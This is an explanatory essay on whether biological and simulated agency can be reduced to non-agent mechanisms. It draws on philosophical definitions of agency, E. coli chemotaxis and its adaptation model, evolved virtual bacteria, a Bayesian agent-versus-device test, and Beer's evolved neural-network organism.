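# Can agency be reduced to processes that are not agents? The evidence from evolved and simulated organisms

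## The question, and what agent and reduction mean

An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. People are the familiar example, but the John Templeton Foundation (2023) says agency seems to be a real and general characteristic of living organisms, and adds that biology has no widely accepted theory of what it is or how it arises. Its example is a film that the biologist David Rogers shot through a microscope in the late 1950s. A human immune cell crawls among red blood cells after a single bacterium, follows it through its zigzags and engulfs it. Almost anyone who watches sees a chase, yet the cell is made of molecules, none of which pursues a goal.

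John Wentworth, an independent researcher on the theory of agents, asked in *Formulating Reductive Agency in Causal Models* (johnswentworth, 2020) how parts that are not agents can make up a system that is one. He called this the reductive agency problem and posed it for causal models, which are diagrams where an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first changes the second. The test of such a model is to set a variable by hand, after which everything downstream of it may change and everything upstream stays the same.

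Agents seem to break that rule. Suppose a farmer waters her field because she expects water to bring a bigger payment at harvest. If the payment is fixed in advance, so that it no longer depends on the crop, she stops watering. The payment comes after the watering, so it cannot have caused the change. She stopped because of her own model of how the payment depends on watering. Wentworth draws such a model as a cloud, a small causal diagram inside the large one, with an arrow running from the cloud to the choice. Since the model includes the choice, the arrow points back inside its own cloud. *Discovering Agents*, a later paper by Kenton and colleagues, builds a formal definition on much the same idea. It counts a system as an agent, roughly, if the system would switch to another way of behaving were its actions to have different effects.

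Wentworth's first answer to his question is that clouds cannot be built from arrows, because a cloud is a different kind of item and no number of arrows adds up to one. His second answer is that a model without clouds may turn into a model with clouds when someone describes it more coarsely. Coarse description, or abstraction, means discarding detail while still being able to answer some of the original questions correctly, including questions about what would happen if somebody intervened. The essay *but where do the variables of my causal model come from* gives a test for a good coarse variable: its effects must be the same whichever low-level arrangement realises it. The temperature of a room passes for most purposes, because the people inside are affected in the same way whichever molecules carry the heat.

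The coarse model can also have a different structure from the detailed one. In a detailed model of a thermostat, the room's temperature moves a switch, the switch runs the boiler, and the boiler changes the temperature, which forms a loop. In the coarse model, a knob sets the temperature. The wiring contains no direct link from the knob to the temperature, but the coarse model still correctly predicts what happens when someone turns the knob.

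Wentworth's worked example is an outlier detector. Ten thermometers measure the temperature of a tank, each with a small, independent error, and a lamp lights if one reading is far from the rest. If the thermometers are left alone, their readings nearly agree and the lamp almost never lights. If somebody sets one thermometer by hand, its reading no longer depends on the tank, and the lamp lights unless the chosen value happens to match the true temperature. The detailed model contains only a comparison of ten numbers, but in the coarse model the lamp responds to the causal diagram itself, because it lights when one of the diagram's arrows is missing. That response is an arrow out of a cloud, so parts with nothing cloudlike about them have produced a cloud. The detector has limits, since the lamp stays dark if all ten thermometers are set to the same wrong value.

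Wentworth acknowledges that this falls short of an agent. The lamp doesn't affect the tank or the thermometers, so there is no arrow from the cloud back inside it, as there is for the farmer. He also has no general theory of which models without agents abstract into models with them, or of which questions can still be answered after the abstraction. One can also object that describing a thing coarsely already requires an agent, and this objection is strongest in the human case. The example therefore shows that ordinary parts can yield one ingredient of agency, which is more than the first answer allowed, but it doesn't show whether they can yield the rest.

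### Three definitions of an agent

Whether anyone has built an agent out of things that are not agents depends on what an agent is, and the literature disagrees about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes what it calls the standard theory, which builds on the work of the philosopher Donald Davidson. On this theory, an agent is a being whose desires, beliefs and intentions cause its movements in the right way. The theory needs the phrase "in the right way" because an intention can cause a movement that is not an action. In Davidson's example, a climber intends to let go of the rope that holds another man, and the intention unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. *Agency* ranks such deviant causal chains as the most serious and persistent problem for the theory.

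Simple organisms pose a different problem for the standard theory, because it requires agents to have mental states that represent the world. Davidson thought that having such states requires language, which would leave humans as the only agents. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, complains that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it hard to say anything positive about more elementary kinds of agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests reading the standard theory as an account of one central kind of agency, which leaves room for simpler kinds.

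Daniel Dennett looked to prediction instead. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. In *True Believers* (1981), he described this as one of three strategies for predicting behaviour. Taking the physical stance means predicting what a thing will do from its constitution and the laws of physics. Taking the design stance means assuming that it works as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. Taking the intentional stance means treating it as rational, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and want given its purpose, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett counts anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively as a believer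 in the fullest sense.

Dennett excludes objects for which the stance adds no predictive power. Without that condition, the test looks far too broad. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will stay put, but everyone already knew it would not move. He includes the thermostat, with perhaps half a dozen "beliefs", as about the simplest case of any interest. Even those beliefs are hardly about heat, since the same mechanism, attached to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

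The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a stricter test, the unity condition, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. Under this condition, an explanation by goals is justified when it covers a range of behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different signals, and chemistry alone is unlikely to reveal what those episodes have in common. A thermostat does poorly on this test because the workings of a switch explain everything it does.

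Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde wanted a definition of agency that depends on neither intentions nor an observer. In *Defining Agency* (2009), they set three conditions that an agent must meet.

The first is individuality, which means the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A table, a pen and a lamp make up a "workplace" only for somebody who uses them as one. If every agent's boundaries depended on an observer in this way, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because it keeps producing the membrane and the chemistry that set it apart.

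Next, the agent must be a source of activity. Barandiaran and colleagues try two ways of making this exact and reject both. Energy will not do, since a gliding bird acts although the wind does most of the work. Nor will statistical influence, since a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it interact with air and gravity in almost the same way. What the diver did was change the terms of the interaction, by jumping. They write this as

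dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), with p in Q

where S is the state of the system, E that of the environment and Q the set of conditions that constrain how the two affect each other. The first two lines are symmetrical. The third breaks the symmetry: during some interval T, the system's own state changes some of those conditions, p. They admit a weakness here, which is that the modeller often chooses what to count as a condition and what as an ordinary variable. For a definition meant to do without an observer, that is an awkward thing to leave to one.

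Last come norms. A planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity, but an agent can fail at what it is doing, and by a standard of its own. Barandiaran and colleagues find the origin of the standard in self-maintenance, activity by which a system keeps up the conditions of its own existence. Some outcomes let such a system carry on and others end it, whatever anyone watching thinks. They run five cases through the conditions:

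| System | Individual? | Source of the activity? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose metabolism guides its swimming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

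The thermostat is not on their list, but the same three conditions can be applied to it. It regulates the heat that passes from boiler to room, so on a generous reading it is a source of activity. It fails on individuality because a manufacturer set its boundary, and on norms because the householder chooses the temperature and a cold room does the device no harm. The thermostat therefore has no agency under the standard theory, barely qualifies under Dennett's, and meets one of the three conditions under the last account.

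A system has its own goals when they arise from what it needs to persist, as a bacterium's do. Its goals are borrowed when a designer set them or an observer attributed them to it, as with a thermostat. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system that only optimises a function fixed from outside should not count as a model of agency.

The definition does not, however, confine agency to living things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes it to require metabolism, and infers that artificial systems lack even this minimal agency. But the paper allows the self-sustaining processes to be habits, patterns of neural activity or sensorimotor loops, and Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, also notes that the three conditions do not mention being alive. On that reading, which seems right, a simulated agent is possible, though the conditions are demanding.

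### Reduction, elimination and emergence

"Reducing" agency can mean several things too. The most modest is explanatory reduction, which means showing that everything a system does as an agent follows from its mechanism and its surroundings. The mechanism is the system's parts, what each does and how they fit together, described without appeal to goals. Explaining an agent this way does not imply that it was an illusion, just as fully explaining an engine does not imply that there is no engine.

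Reduction by definition is the stronger claim that being an agent just is having a certain non-agent make-up. The standard theory is a reduction of this kind, because it replaces the agent's role in an action with the causal roles of desires, beliefs and intentions. Agent-causal theorists hold instead that the agent, as a lasting thing, has an irreducible power to bring events about. Wallace reports in *Agency* that the standard reduction is incredible to common sense, because the agent appears to be missing from it. A definition can also make reduction trivially true. If "agent" means "feedback loop with a set point", then every central heating system is an agent that reduces to mechanisms, but this gives doubters no reason to change their minds. An explanatory reduction requires no such claim about what "agent" means. One can explain a cell's pursuit by its chemistry and accept that a quite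 different chemistry could also support a pursuit, which philosophers call multiple realisation.

Elimination is the strongest claim, that no agent remains once the mechanism is known. The best-known case for it starts from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument, which *Antireductionist Interventionism* (Stern and Eva, 2020) discusses. Suppose that every event has a complete physical explanation, and that a complete explanation in one set of properties leaves nothing for any other set to cause. Then if an agent's goals are distinct from its physical properties, the goals do nothing. Critics reply with James Woodward's account of causation, in which a cause is roughly anything one can change to change the effect. Goals could then be causes alongside molecules. But Alexander Gebharter has argued that the formal theory behind Woodward's account supports Kim.

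Biologists have a more practical version of the dispute. *Biological agency*, a paper in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, disputes the view of some biologists that neither physiological mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency. It argues that complex feedback mechanisms, which evolve by selection, explain the same phenomena better, and that there is no evidence that talk of agency could advance experiments. This may well be right about what helps in a laboratory. But if agency can be explained by simpler processes, we would expect feedback mechanisms to account for these phenomena, so a further argument is needed to eliminate agency altogether.

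Dennett gives a reason to resist elimination. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and foresee each motion of his fingers on the telephone. If that is all they see, they miss that countless other finger motions, or another person's voice, would have had the same effect on the market. That pattern is a fact about the world, and describing it requires reference to beliefs and desires. Dennett is arguing for the existence of the pattern, not of an extra force that moves molecules, so his argument is compatible with explanatory reduction and opposes only elimination.

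People who discuss emergence often blur these positions. A property of a whole is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts but is hard to foresee from them, and strongly emergent if it does not follow from them at all. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes a view close to weak emergence in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*. He accepts that the universe is ultimately quantum fields evolving by a fixed rule, and also that a useful explanation of why air travel has become so bad will mention politics and economics, not quarks. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, makes a stronger claim about agents, that self-maintaining systems ground a specific form of causality in which actions take the place of events and norms take the place of laws. If this causality follows from the organisation of the parts, the emergence is weak and the claim does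 not conflict with explanatory reduction.

### What an evolutionary simulation would have to show

An evolutionary simulation is a computer model in which varying, inherited designs are copied at different rates over many generations. The researcher chooses a format for the designs, such as a list of numbers that set how strongly each sensor of a simulated creature drives each of its motors, and fills a population with random lists. The program builds a creature from each list, runs it in a simulated world, and scores what it did using a fitness function the researcher wrote. It copies the high scorers more often than the low scorers, changes a few numbers at random in each copy, and replaces the old population with the copies. After many rounds, the creatures may do something well that nobody programmed them to do. Some simulations have no fitness function. Their designs are programs that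 copy themselves, and the ones that copy fastest or last longest spread.

Simulated creatures are useful for the reductive agency problem because researchers can inspect every part of them. Much of the mechanism in a real cell is still unknown, but in a simulation a researcher can read every number, freeze the run, change one connection and replay the same moment. Simulation also rules out strong emergence, because everything that happens in the run follows from the rules, the starting state and the random numbers. If an agent appears in the run, weak emergence was enough to produce it. Someone who thinks that agency is strongly emergent must therefore deny that it is an agent, and needs a reason for denying it.

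A demonstration of this kind has to establish three claims, and each case from the bacterium onwards is judged by them. First, the organism must be an agent by a stated definition, and its goals must not simply be the researcher's fitness function renamed. Second, its mechanism must explain everything it does as an agent. Having the program is not enough, because the code can determine every step of a creature's behaviour without anyone understanding how the creature steers. The explanation has to identify the parts involved and correctly predict what happens when someone alters them. Third, the result must bear on other agents. A complete account of one small simulated creature covers only that creature, so extending it to cells and people needs a separate argument.

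## A bacterium that swims towards food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food by swimming. Biologists call movement towards or away from a chemical chemotaxis, and they know a great deal about how *E. coli* does it. This makes the bacterium a good natural organism on which to try the three claims before turning to simulated ones.

The cell swims with several flagella, thin filaments that each have a rotary motor at the base. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the flagella wind together into a propeller and the cell swims roughly straight, which biologists call a run. When the motors turn clockwise, the flagella separate and the cell tumbles, then sets off in a new, random direction. A run typically lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second.

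The cell cannot choose a direction, but it reaches food because it tumbles less often while conditions are improving, so runs that happen to lead towards food last longer than runs that lead away. If a cell could move only along a line, and its runs lasted an average of 1.2 seconds towards the food and 1 second away from it, it would approach the food at about 9% of its swimming speed on average, ignoring the time spent tumbling.

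A chain of proteins connects the food to the motors. Receptors in the cell's membrane switch between active and inactive states. An active receptor switches on CheA, an enzyme that attaches phosphate to a protein called CheY. CheY with phosphate attached binds to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise. Another protein, CheZ, removes the phosphate, so the signal soon fades. Food molecules that bind to a receptor make it less likely to be active, so more food means less CheY with phosphate and fewer tumbles. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) describes the tumbles as random events whose rate depends on CheY with phosphate. The chemistry therefore sets how often the cell tumbles on average, but not when each tumble happens.

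The cell has to respond to whether food is increasing. If it responded only to how much there is, it would almost stop tumbling in a rich spot and swim straight out again. The cell is only about two thousandths of a millimetre long, too short for the food at its two ends to differ much, so it compares the present with the recent past. Its memory consists of methyl groups, small chemical tags on the receptors that make them more active. An enzyme called CheR adds the tags and another, CheB, removes them. Both enzymes work slowly compared with the rest of the chain, so the tags reflect the food level a little while ago, while the binding of food to the receptors reflects the current level.

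### The adaptation rule

In 1997 Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler published a model of this memory. They assumed that CheR adds tags to all receptors at a constant rate, and that CheB removes them only from active receptors. In simplified form,

dm/dt = k_R − k_B·A

where m is the average number of tags on a receptor, A is the fraction of receptors that are active, and k_R and k_B are the rates at which the two enzymes work. Activity rises with m and falls with food. The number of tags stops changing only when k_R = k_B·A, which means that A = k_R/k_B. The food level does not appear in this result. If k_R is 0.1 per second and k_B is 0.3 per second, activity always settles at one third.

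Suppose a cell at this resting level swims into more food, and its activity drops to 0.2, so it tumbles less. Then m grows at 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04 tags per second, and the extra tags push activity back up to one third. If the food then thins out and activity jumps to 0.5, the cell tumbles more, and m shrinks at 0.05 tags per second until activity returns to one third. Steady food, at any level, therefore has no lasting effect on tumbling. The rates here are illustrative. *Chemotactic response and adaptation dynamics in Escherichia coli* (2010) fitted a version of the model in which removal levels off at high activity, and found rates of about 0.003 and 0.014 per second.

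*Description of chemical systems by means of response functions* analyses a linear version of the model, in which present activity is a weighted sum of past signals, and proves that the weights add up to zero. Recent and earlier food therefore affect activity equally in opposite directions, so the cell compares the two, and their effects cancel if the concentration has not changed. According to *Dynamic response phenotypes*, activity depends only on u·e^(−γm) over a wide range of concentrations, where u is the concentration of food, m is the number of tags and γ is a constant. If the food doubles, (ln 2)/γ extra tags cancel the change exactly. The comparison therefore depends on the ratio between concentrations, and a cell adapted to a low level responds to a doubling just as a cell adapted to a high level does.

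The rule also predicts what happens to altered cells. Doubling k_R by giving the cell more CheR makes activity settle at two thirds. The cell then tumbles more at rest, but it still returns to its resting rate after a change in food. *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* extends the argument to models in which CheR works only on inactive receptors. In these models, tags are added more slowly and removed faster as activity rises. Because both rates depend only on activity, they match at a single level of activity, however much food there is. *Perfect and near perfect adaptation in a model of bacterial chemotaxis* reports that experiments published in 1999 supported the prediction, with cells adapting precisely across large variations in the amounts of these proteins. So the explanation of steering identifies the parts and predicts the effects of altering them, as a mechanism must.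 The rule doesn't cover how the cell feeds, grows and repairs itself, which matters if those activities are what make food a goal.

### Bacteria that evolved in a computer

Goldstein and Soyer (2008), in *Evolution of Taxis Responses in Virtual Bacteria*, simulated bacteria that began with no response to food, to see what kind of response would evolve. They put 1,000 bacteria in a square world, 100 units on each side, with a patch of food in the middle. Each bacterium had a receptor, a motor and a few proteins that at first did not affect one another. At every time step it either swam 0.2 units forward or tumbled, and the activity of its last protein set the chance of a tumble. After 5,000 steps, the program repeatedly drew five bacteria at random and copied the one that had met the most food, until it had a new population. One copy in ten had a small random change in how strongly one protein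 affected another.

The bacteria soon became good at staying near the food. They swam straight when there was little food and tumbled more when there was a lot, and they kept tumbling for as long as the food was there. This response is the reverse of *E. coli*'s and has no adaptation. It became dominant in every run, with pathways of two to five proteins.

This works because a tumbling bacterium stays where it is. Suppose the bacteria tumble on 90% of steps in a rich place and 50% in a poor one. Then on each step, 10% of those in the rich place move, compared with 50% of those in the poor place. If those that move are equally likely to go in either direction, the numbers moving each way are equal only when the rich place holds five times as many bacteria. Goldstein and Soyer use the same reasoning to show that, with a sensitive enough motor, the bacteria collect roughly in proportion to the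 food.

They then tested whether *E. coli*'s response had failed to evolve only because it was hard to reach. They started five runs with pathways like *E. coli*'s, and evolution replaced them every time. Making the food vary from one generation to the next, or removing the wrap-around edges of the world so that food was scarcer, produced some pathways with partial adaptation. One adapted perfectly, but only over a narrow range of food levels.

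We shouldn't conclude that *E. coli* has an inferior design, because the virtual receptors had no sites for methyl tags and a virtual tumble took as long as a step of swimming, whereas a real tumble is about a tenth as long as a run. *Evolution of response dynamics underlying bacterial chemotaxis* (Soyer and Goldstein, 2011) later modelled the duration of tumbles explicitly and found that a direct response to the amount of food works well when sensitivity is low and cells spend much of their time tumbling. The simple response also occurs in real bacteria. Some other species tumble more as attractant increases, and so do mutant *E. coli* that lack most of the usual chemotaxis proteins but still find their way to attractants.

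The simulation provides a complete food-finding mechanism that nobody designed, and shows that several different pathways can work. It gives weaker support to the claim that the organism has goals of its own. The virtual bacteria absorb food without using it up, and a bacterium that finds none still survives all 5,000 steps. Food matters only because the program counts it when choosing which bacteria to copy, so if the bacteria have a goal, it is set by the fitness function that Goldstein and Soyer wrote.

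### Whether the real bacterium is an agent

A real bacterium does need food, and many biologists and philosophers consider that enough, or nearly enough, to make it an agent. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024) take the broadest view. In *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, they define agency as the overall activity by which an organism keeps itself alive and operates in its environment. By this definition, even metabolism is agency, and every living cell has it. *Mind Everywhere* defines an agent as a system with the capacity to promote its goals, and includes cells, organisms and social groups. Bourrat and Barron (2026) are more careful. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, they ask whether a thing moved to a random place in its normal surroundings could keep itself going and reproduce. A free-living cell usually could, but a gene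 could not, because it depends on its exact place in the cell's machinery. Passing this test makes the bacterium a candidate for having goals, though they leave open whether it represents its surroundings.

Rosslenbroich and colleagues add that a cell's agency is not reducible to its molecules, because the parts produce the whole, which in turn regulates them. But circular dependence doesn't prevent explanation. In the adaptation rule, activity changes the number of tags and the tags change activity, and one line of mathematics describes the loop. They also point out, correctly, that only an intact cell can do these things. But a mechanism includes the arrangement of its parts, so we should expect it to stop working when that arrangement is broken up.

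The main sceptics are James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne. In *Biological agency* (2025), they make their case for feedback mechanisms and natural selection, and also argue that behaviour alone is consistent with too many goals. Organisms reliably die, and many reliably stay in contact with the ground, but nobody thinks these are their goals. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (*Is Life Just Different?*, 2026) that "agency" gets its meaning from human talk of intentions, beliefs and deliberation. He thinks the claim that organisms devise their own goals is untestable unless they can report their mental states.

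Defining goals by self-maintenance can explain why death and the ground are not goals, since death ends the organism and touching the ground does not sustain it. DiFrisco and Gawne give a harder case. Males of the marsupial genus *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they die soon after the breeding season, while males that researchers keep from mating live longer. Self-maintenance alone would imply that mating is not one of their goals, but if reproduction also counts, natural selection seems to determine goals after all. This is a real difficulty for the definition, but less of one for the bacterium, since food serves both its survival and its reproduction.

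The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work DiFrisco and Gawne criticise, told Quanta that by agency she means only the physical outcomes of natural processes, and nothing conscious. Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, complains that DiFrisco and Gawne "tilted at a broad target", though he agrees that anyone who claims mechanisms cannot explain agency should face a high standard of proof. Much of the dispute is therefore over whether agency is anything beyond physical processes. The John Templeton Foundation argues against inferring that agency is an illusion because atoms lack it, since atoms also lack emotions and we do not conclude that animals have none. This analogy counters one argument for eliminating agency, but it doesn't show that a bacterium is an agent.

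The details of chemotaxis complicate the case that agency can be reduced to processes that are not agents. Barandiaran and colleagues gave a bacterium whose metabolism guides its swimming as their clear example of an agent. According to *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, *E. coli* moves towards certain attractants in direct response to their concentration, whatever the state of its metabolism. The adaptation rule contains no variable for hunger, so a starving cell and a well-fed one with the same receptors and enzymes would steer alike. But the cell can also steer in other ways. Goldstein and Soyer suggest that in mutants that lack the usual proteins, a product of metabolism acts directly on the motor. The cell as a whole may therefore meet the definition of an agent even if its best-known pathway does not.

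Sceptics have also doubted that bacteria decide anything. *Cell consciousness* (2024) reports that most bacterial sensory pathways work independently, with no common decision-making process. Chemotaxis is a partial exception, because receptors for different attractants act on the same supply of CheY. A cell between two foods therefore responds to their combined effect. Whether adding up signals in this way counts as deciding depends on how strictly "decision" is defined.

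López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, conclude that there is no consensus on the threshold at which a self-organising or goal-directed system becomes an agent. They propose that an agent must adjust how it interacts with its surroundings by anticipating possible futures, and that this anticipation must arise from its own organisation. *E. coli* arguably qualifies, since extending a run when food has been rising pays off only if food tends to keep rising. But one could reply that the cell considers no futures and that evolution has merely built this regularity into its chemistry. Under their proposal, the dispute becomes one about what counts as anticipation, which is probably easier to test but still unsettled.

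### The bacterium and the thermostat

Like a thermostat, the cell corrects departures from a set point. A thermostat's set point is the temperature of the room, which is what its owner cares about, whereas the bacterium's is the activity of its receptors, one third in the example. We would not call keeping a third of its receptors active the bacterium's goal, since it needs temporary departures from that level to reach food. So we cannot identify the goal by finding a set point in the mechanism, and have to look at what the behaviour does for the cell.

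Food gives the bacterium the energy and material to rebuild its receptors, its motors and the rest of itself, whereas a warm room does nothing comparable for a thermostat. López-Díaz and Gershenson criticise accounts such as that of Barandiaran and colleagues as too permissive, because a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat are stable too. The criticism seems unfair, since the requirement that a system have a norm of its own already rules out the thermostat.

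Bennett's unity condition allows behaviour to be explained by goals only where no single mechanism covers it. By this condition, the bacterium is closer to the thermostat than it first appears, because one pathway explains most of its food-finding. The case for explaining its behaviour by goals depends on the other ways it finds food, such as the one the mutants use.

### Agency as a failure to predict

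A different reason to doubt that a fully explained bacterium could be an agent comes from *Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. It proposes that agency is often only an observer's inability to explain and predict. Characters in a computer game seem less like agents as the player learns their habits, and a faulty program may seem hostile to a user but merely buggy to its programmer. In this account, the impression of agency comes from failing to form any useful prediction. Plain randomness doesn't count, because someone who knows that a coin is fair already knows all that can be predicted about its tosses.

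If this were right, explaining the organism would remove its agency, so no demonstration that agency reduces to processes that are not agents could succeed. One commenter's experience offers some support. After enough practice at a fighting game, he found his friends as predictable as computer opponents, and then the best player in his state told him that he himself played like a robot.

Other commenters object that this confuses agency with things that often accompany it, since a predictable player may look stupid but is still trying to win. One points out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, seems intelligent even to its programmers when they play against it. Another thinks the examples involve players who were predictably wrong, and that an expert who could foresee an opponent's good moves and follow the reasoning behind them would hardly call the opponent a robot.

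The most direct reply comes from a commenter who wrote a simulation of a robot. In its hunting mode, the robot predictably finds and eats virtual food particles. He is willing to call it a limited sort of agent, "even though I wrote it and know exactly how it works". This is only one person's use of a word, and the robot's goals presumably come from him. But it shows that someone can understand a mechanism completely and still find it natural to describe the resulting behaviour by its goal.

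The bacterium provides a stronger objection to the view that agency is the observer's ignorance. Over several decades, biologists have worked out how *E. coli* steers. If the view were right, the bacterium would have been losing its agency as they learned more, even though it hadn't changed, and it would still be an agent to anyone who didn't know their findings. The essayist accepts this kind of consequence, and holds that agency is relative to the observer and that humans would have none in the eyes of a superintelligence. That may be true of the impression of agency. It's much less plausible for whether food keeps the cell alive, which doesn't depend on what anyone knows.

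### Comparing agent and device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, also make agency relative to an observer, but they base it on success in prediction. They turned Dennett's stances into a calculation. A device hypothesis describes a system by a rule that connects its inputs to its outputs. An agent hypothesis describes it by a goal, and assumes that it usually takes the best available action for reaching that goal. The observer starts by giving the two kinds of hypothesis equal probability, watches what the system does, and applies Bayes' rule:

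P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each term on the right averages over many particular goals or rules.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal could be any of the balloons, while a device could react only to its last move and what was in front of it. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

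| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 were enough | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The results are sensible, but they depend on which hypotheses the observer includes. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Agent hypotheses that allowed for a change of goal predicted this path far better than the device hypotheses did, but those that didn't allow for it predicted the path worse.

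The method also explains why the thermostat is hard to classify. "If it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple, so Orseau and colleagues place it on the border between device and agent. The part of AlphaGo that proposes moves without searching ahead is entirely reactive, but a mechanical description of it is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. Bourrat and Barron similarly note that explanations by goals can be briefer and need less computation than step-by-step ones, at the risk of leaving out important details.

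Suppose an experimenter places food at random to the left or right of a system, such as a bacterium, ten times, and the system goes to the food nine times. The hypothesis "it seeks food and is 90% reliable" gives this series of results a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.0387. The hypothesis "it moves at random" gives it 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098, so the results favour food-seeking by about 40 to 1. But the device rule "turn towards the stronger signal, with 90% reliability" also gives 0.0387, because the signal is always stronger on the side with the food. The results therefore favour neither the agent hypothesis nor the device hypothesis.

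More trials of the same kind would not help, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions. The experimenter needs a test where they differ, such as a decoy that gives off the signal on the side without food. If the system went to the decoy in nine of ten trials, the results would favour the device rule over "seeks food" by 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to 1. *E. coli* might well follow such a decoy, because its main pathway responds to the attractant and not to what the cell gains from it. But the observer could then change the goal to "seeks the attractant", and the two hypotheses would again make the same predictions.

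The tie shows that evidence of goal-seeking need not be evidence against a mechanism. Both descriptions can be true of one system, so establishing the device rule does not refute the description by goals. The 40 to 1 result is evidence only against random movement, and does not show that the system contains a goal in addition to the rule. The test also does not distinguish a system's own goals from borrowed ones, since a toy robot that turns towards a lamp nine times out of ten would get the same score as a bacterium that turns towards sugar. To distinguish them, the experimenter would have to remove the lamp and the sugar permanently and see which of the two systems falls apart.

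## An evolved neural network that catches circles and avoids diamonds

Goldstein and Soyer's virtual bacteria needed only a few proteins to stay near food. Randall Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003) analyses a simulated organism that uses a small nervous system to tell two shapes apart, moving around to see them better. Beer wanted an example of minimally cognitive behaviour, by which he means the simplest behaviour that raises interesting questions about cognition.

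The organism has a round body, 30 units across, that can move only left and right. Objects fall towards it one at a time at a steady speed, starting up to 50 units to either side. Some are circles 30 units across, and others are diamonds with sides of 30 units and a width of about 42. Seven rays fan out from the body over an angle of 30 degrees. An object that crosses a ray stimulates that ray's sensory neuron, more strongly the closer the object is to the body. The seven sensory neurons connect to five interneurons, which connect to one another and to two motor neurons that push the body in opposite directions. The left half of the network mirrors the right.

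Beer fixed this layout and let evolution set the numbers, such as the strength of each connection. A design's fitness was its average score over 24 trials. A trial scored 1 − |d| for a circle and |d| for a diamond, where d is the horizontal distance between the centres of the object and the organism at the end of the fall. The formula only makes sense if d is a fraction of some maximum distance. An organism that finished a quarter of the maximum distance away would then score 0.75 for a circle and 0.25 for a diamond.

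After 80 generations, the best design scored 99.83% on the 24 trials. On 10,000 new trials with random starting positions, it scored 97.08%. Seven of the fourteen runs produced an organism that scored over 90%, and Beer analysed the best one. It still makes some mistakes. For example, if a diamond starts exactly above the organism's middle, the organism catches it, because the body, the network and the scene are all symmetrical and nothing favours left over right.

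### A neuron that stores one bit

The network is a continuous-time recurrent neural network, which means that its neurons change smoothly over time and their connections can form loops. Izquierdo (2024), in *Evolution of Embodied Agents on a Numerical Cognition Task*, uses the same kind of network and writes the equation for each neuron in essentially this form:

τ_i · dy_i/dt = −y_i + Σ_j w_ji · σ(y_j + θ_j) + I_i

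Here y_i is the state of neuron i, and dy_i/dt is how fast it changes. The neuron responds quickly if the time constant τ_i is small and slowly if τ_i is large. The weight w_ji is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, positive if j excites i and negative if j inhibits it. The bias θ_j sets how easily neuron j becomes active. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a neuron's state into an output between 0 and 1, and Σ_j adds up the contributions of all the neurons, including neuron i. I_i is the input from the sensors. The term −y_i makes the state fade towards zero without input from neurons or sensors.

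A single neuron that excites itself already has a memory. Take a self-connection of 8, a bias of −4 and no input. The equation becomes τ · dy/dt = −y + 8σ(y − 4), so the state rises where 8σ(y − 4) is greater than y and falls where it is smaller. (These numbers are an illustration and do not come from Beer's network.)

| State y | 8σ(y − 4) | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.17 | Stays, and returns if disturbed |
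| 3 | 2.15 | Falls towards 0.17 |
| 4 | 4 | Stays only if nothing disturbs it |
| 5 | 5.85 | Rises towards 7.83 |
| 7.83 | 7.83 | Stays, and returns if disturbed |

The neuron therefore rests near 0.17 or near 7.83, with a tipping point at 4. If it is in the low state, an input of 2 lasting four time constants carries it past the tipping point, and it stays high after the input stops. An input of −2 for the same time brings it back down. An input weaker than about 1.07 can't carry it across, however long it lasts. The neuron's state thus stores one bit, which records whether the last strong input was positive or negative.

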